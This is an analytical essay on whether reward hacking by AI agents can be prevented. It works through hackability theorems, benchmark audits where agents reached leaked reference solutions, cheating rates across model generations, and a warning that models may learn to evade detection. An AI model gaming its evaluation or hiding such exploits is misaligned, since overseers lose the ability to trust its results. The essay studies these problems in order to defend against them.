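An agent can use an exploit only if it can find it, so the move from NP to Σ₂ᵖ for agents that solve integer programs may support the fourth premise less than it seems to. Suppose an agent would earn a huge reward by guessing a random 128-bit key. In the bilevel model, the designer has to deal with this exploit because an exact optimizer would use it. A real agent would have to search about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, so the designer can safely ignore it.

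A pessimist can reply that the designer must exclude every exploit, because the agent needs only one. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible exploits, and the designer independently overlooks each with probability 0.1 percent. The chance that she overlooks none is only 37 percent. An agent that finds each remaining exploit with probability 10 percent finds at least one about 9.5 percent of the time. An agent that finds every remaining exploit succeeds 63 percent of the time. To hold this stronger agent to 9.5 percent, the designer would have to overlook only a tenth as many exploits.

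In this example, the designer must become more thorough in proportion to the agent's skill, which is demanding but not hopeless. The assumption of independence could make the task look harder or easier than it is, because a single rule can block many exploits and a single oversight can leave many open. In Luo and colleagues' audit, many violations came from one source, the stored history of a software project, which contained the reference solutions.

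The designer can also permit a few behaviors she understands and penalize everything else. She then doesn't need to list the exploits, if her penalties cover every behavior except the permitted ones. But she loses much of the benefit of a capable agent, because she also penalizes good solutions she hasn't thought of.

Capable AI systems can help the designer too. Luo and colleagues describe a project in which one system looked for exploits in benchmark tasks, a second repaired them, and a third checked that honest solutions still passed. Of the 1,968 tasks examined, 16 percent were exploitable from the task description alone. On KernelBench, the repairs reduced the success rate of attacks from 62 percent to zero. The repairs were tested against that project's attacker, and a stronger one might do better.

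The record across model generations is mixed. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found an opportunity. The SWE-Bench Pro rates rose for several generations, then fell sharply for the latest models from both companies. Better training could explain the fall, but METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, they may have learned to evade detection. A falling rate of detected exploits therefore does not by itself show that designers are catching up.

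### Does a good penalty exist?

No amount of computing will find suitable penalties if none exist. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied existence by asking when improving a policy under a proxy reward could make it worse under the true one. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

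> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected totals under the two reward functions. Otherwise the pair is unhackable. A proxy can be unhackable in an uninteresting way, either because it gives every policy the same value (it is trivial) or because it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does (it is equivalent).

In the ticket example, the designer's true reward is 0 for A and B and 1 for C. If she sets penalties of 2.5 on A and 3 on B, the net rewards are 7.5, 6 and 8. When the agent must pick a single option, the true reward and its proxy, the net reward, form an unhackable pair, because switching to an option with a higher net reward never lowers the true reward. The pair is also interesting, since the proxy ranks A above B even though their true rewards are equal.

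If the agent can randomize, it can pick B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1. This mixture earns an average net reward of 6.2 and is worth 0.1 on average to the designer. Switching from the mixture to A raises the agent's net reward to 7.5 but lowers the true value to 0. The same two reward functions are therefore hackable when the agent can randomize.

Skalse and colleagues proved that every pair of nontrivial, non-equivalent reward functions is hackable when the policy set contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust all its action probabilities slightly and independently. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does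 not prevent this, because those sets also contain open sets.

By contrast, they concluded that an interesting unhackable proxy always exists for finite sets of policies, such as the policies that fix one action per state. To find one, they gradually change the true reward into its negative. Before any policies swap places in the ranking, some of them tie, and the reward function at that point has not reversed any comparison.

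*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem. The policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. With only A and C to choose from, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them. These proxies are equivalent, hackable and trivial respectively, so no interesting unhackable proxy exists in this case. The condition excludes only such degenerate cases. The paper also gives a new proof of the theorem on open sets, which needs no correction.

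Many trained systems fall under neither theorem. A neural network with fewer adjustable parameters than there are action probabilities cannot vary all the probabilities independently, so its policies can form an infinite set that contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues show by example that an interesting unhackable proxy exists for some such sets but not for others.

Unhackability is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. With net rewards of 7.5, 6 and 8, an exact optimizer picks C even though the pair is hackable on mixtures. An agent whose average net reward is within 0.1 of the maximum still picks C at least 80 percent of the time. Skalse and colleagues give an example of an unhackable proxy that can produce a poor result. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom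 equally but gives no reward for the kitchen is unhackable on deterministic policies, yet the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a weaker definition from Laidlaw and co-workers that is closer to the designer's concern. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if optimizing it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference policy picks A, B and C with equal probability, penalties of 2.5 and 3 do not make the proxy hackable, because the optimizer's true reward is 1 and the reference policy's is 1/3.

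The theorem on open sets therefore does not rule out good penalties, such as large ones that deter an agent from a list of forbidden actions. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Does the designer know enough to state the problem?

The hardness proofs assume that the designer knows the agent's options, their consequences and her own goal. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes planning, which means computing a solution from a known model, from learning, which means finding out about the model through interaction. The NP-hardness result in this setting concerns planning. If the designer leaves an exploit out of her model, she will compute the best penalties for the wrong problem, and a faster computer will not correct the error.

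The benchmark failures look more like gaps in knowledge than failures of computation. The designers had left reference solutions where the agents could reach them. In Luo and colleagues' case studies, small changes blocked access once the researchers had identified all the relevant routes. In *Better Call Reward*, a penalty for abstaining was missing.

Even a small error in the designer's model can matter if the task is long. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays in operation. One action is safe, while the other has a 1 percent chance of ending the operation at each step. The designer tests penalties in a simulator that swaps the two actions, so each of its probabilities is off by only 1 percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe policy is worth 10 and the risky one about 9.17, but the simulator reverses these values. With a discount factor of 0.99, the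 true values are 100 and about 50, so the same reversal makes the simulator wrong by about 50 for each policy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this construction to show that its bound on such reversals is tight. Suppose the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point and per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1. At the shorter horizon, if the simulator scores one policy more than 0.83 above another, the second policy cannot beat the first by more than 0.83 in reality. At the longer horizon, the limit is almost 50. A designer with an imperfect simulator can therefore trust large differences between policies in short tasks, but the same error could make a long test worthless.

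A designer's own goal may be harder to describe than the environment. A reward for washing dishes leaves out the many other things she wants a household robot to respect. Skalse and colleagues infer from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task will be hackable with respect to her broader values, so rewards must encode those values or risk being hacked. They caution against strong conclusions, however, because their definition is so strict. The weaker definition shows that a narrow reward can still lead to an acceptable optimum.

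### Is reward hacking structurally unavoidable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that reward hacking can arise for reasons unrelated to computing time. It models quality as N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent divides limited effort among all N, guided partly by the evaluation, with weight λ, and partly by the designer's goal, with weight 1 − λ. Only the designer's goal favors effort on the dimensions outside the evaluation, so the agent gives them too little.

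Suppose two dimensions are equally important, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one, with a reward weight equal to its true importance. If λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 percent of its effort on the covered dimension, and total quality is 5 percent below the best possible. If λ = 0.1, it spends 55 percent there, and the loss is about 0.1 percent. The proof shows only that there is some loss, which may be small.

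The proof depends on the assumption that some valuable dimensions earn no reward. Wang and Huang state a weaker axiom, that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. But the designer's objective in their model is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, so an evaluator that reported this sum would have only one dimension and cause no distortion. In response to a similar objection, they argue that a single score leaves most directions in quality uncontrolled. That does no harm if the score rises in exactly the direction the designer values. Nobody has such an evaluator for most complex tasks, so the obstacle is again a lack of information.

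Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because pairs of tools create new ways for things to go wrong. If each tool adds one dimension and a fifth of all pairs add another, 10 tools give 19 dimensions and 100 tools give 1,090. An evaluator that covers one dimension per tool covers 53 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9 percent with 100. They conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit. This conclusion assumes that harm increases as coverage falls, which their earlier proposition does not prove. The new dimensions might matter very little, and one rule might cover many of them.

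Their version of the claim about capability is an explicit conjecture that, beyond some threshold, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it. More capability could then make the designer worse off. The conjecture also assumes that evaluation becomes no more effective as the agent's capability grows, and they have not completed the proof. Designers who use stronger AI systems to find exploits are trying to make that assumption false.

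*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. A reward compresses a complicated human goal into a simple score, so very different behaviors can earn the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Strong optimization then pushes the agent toward whichever is easier to produce, and the agent and evaluator may adapt to each other without removing the flaw.

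The compression account of reward hacking is a hypothesis that organizes many observed cases, not a derived theorem, although one passage describes reward hacking as inevitable. Compression is harmless if it merges only equally good behaviors. Problems arise when a worse behavior earns at least as much reward as a better one and the agent can find it. Whether that happens depends on the evaluator, the available behaviors and how hard the agent searches.
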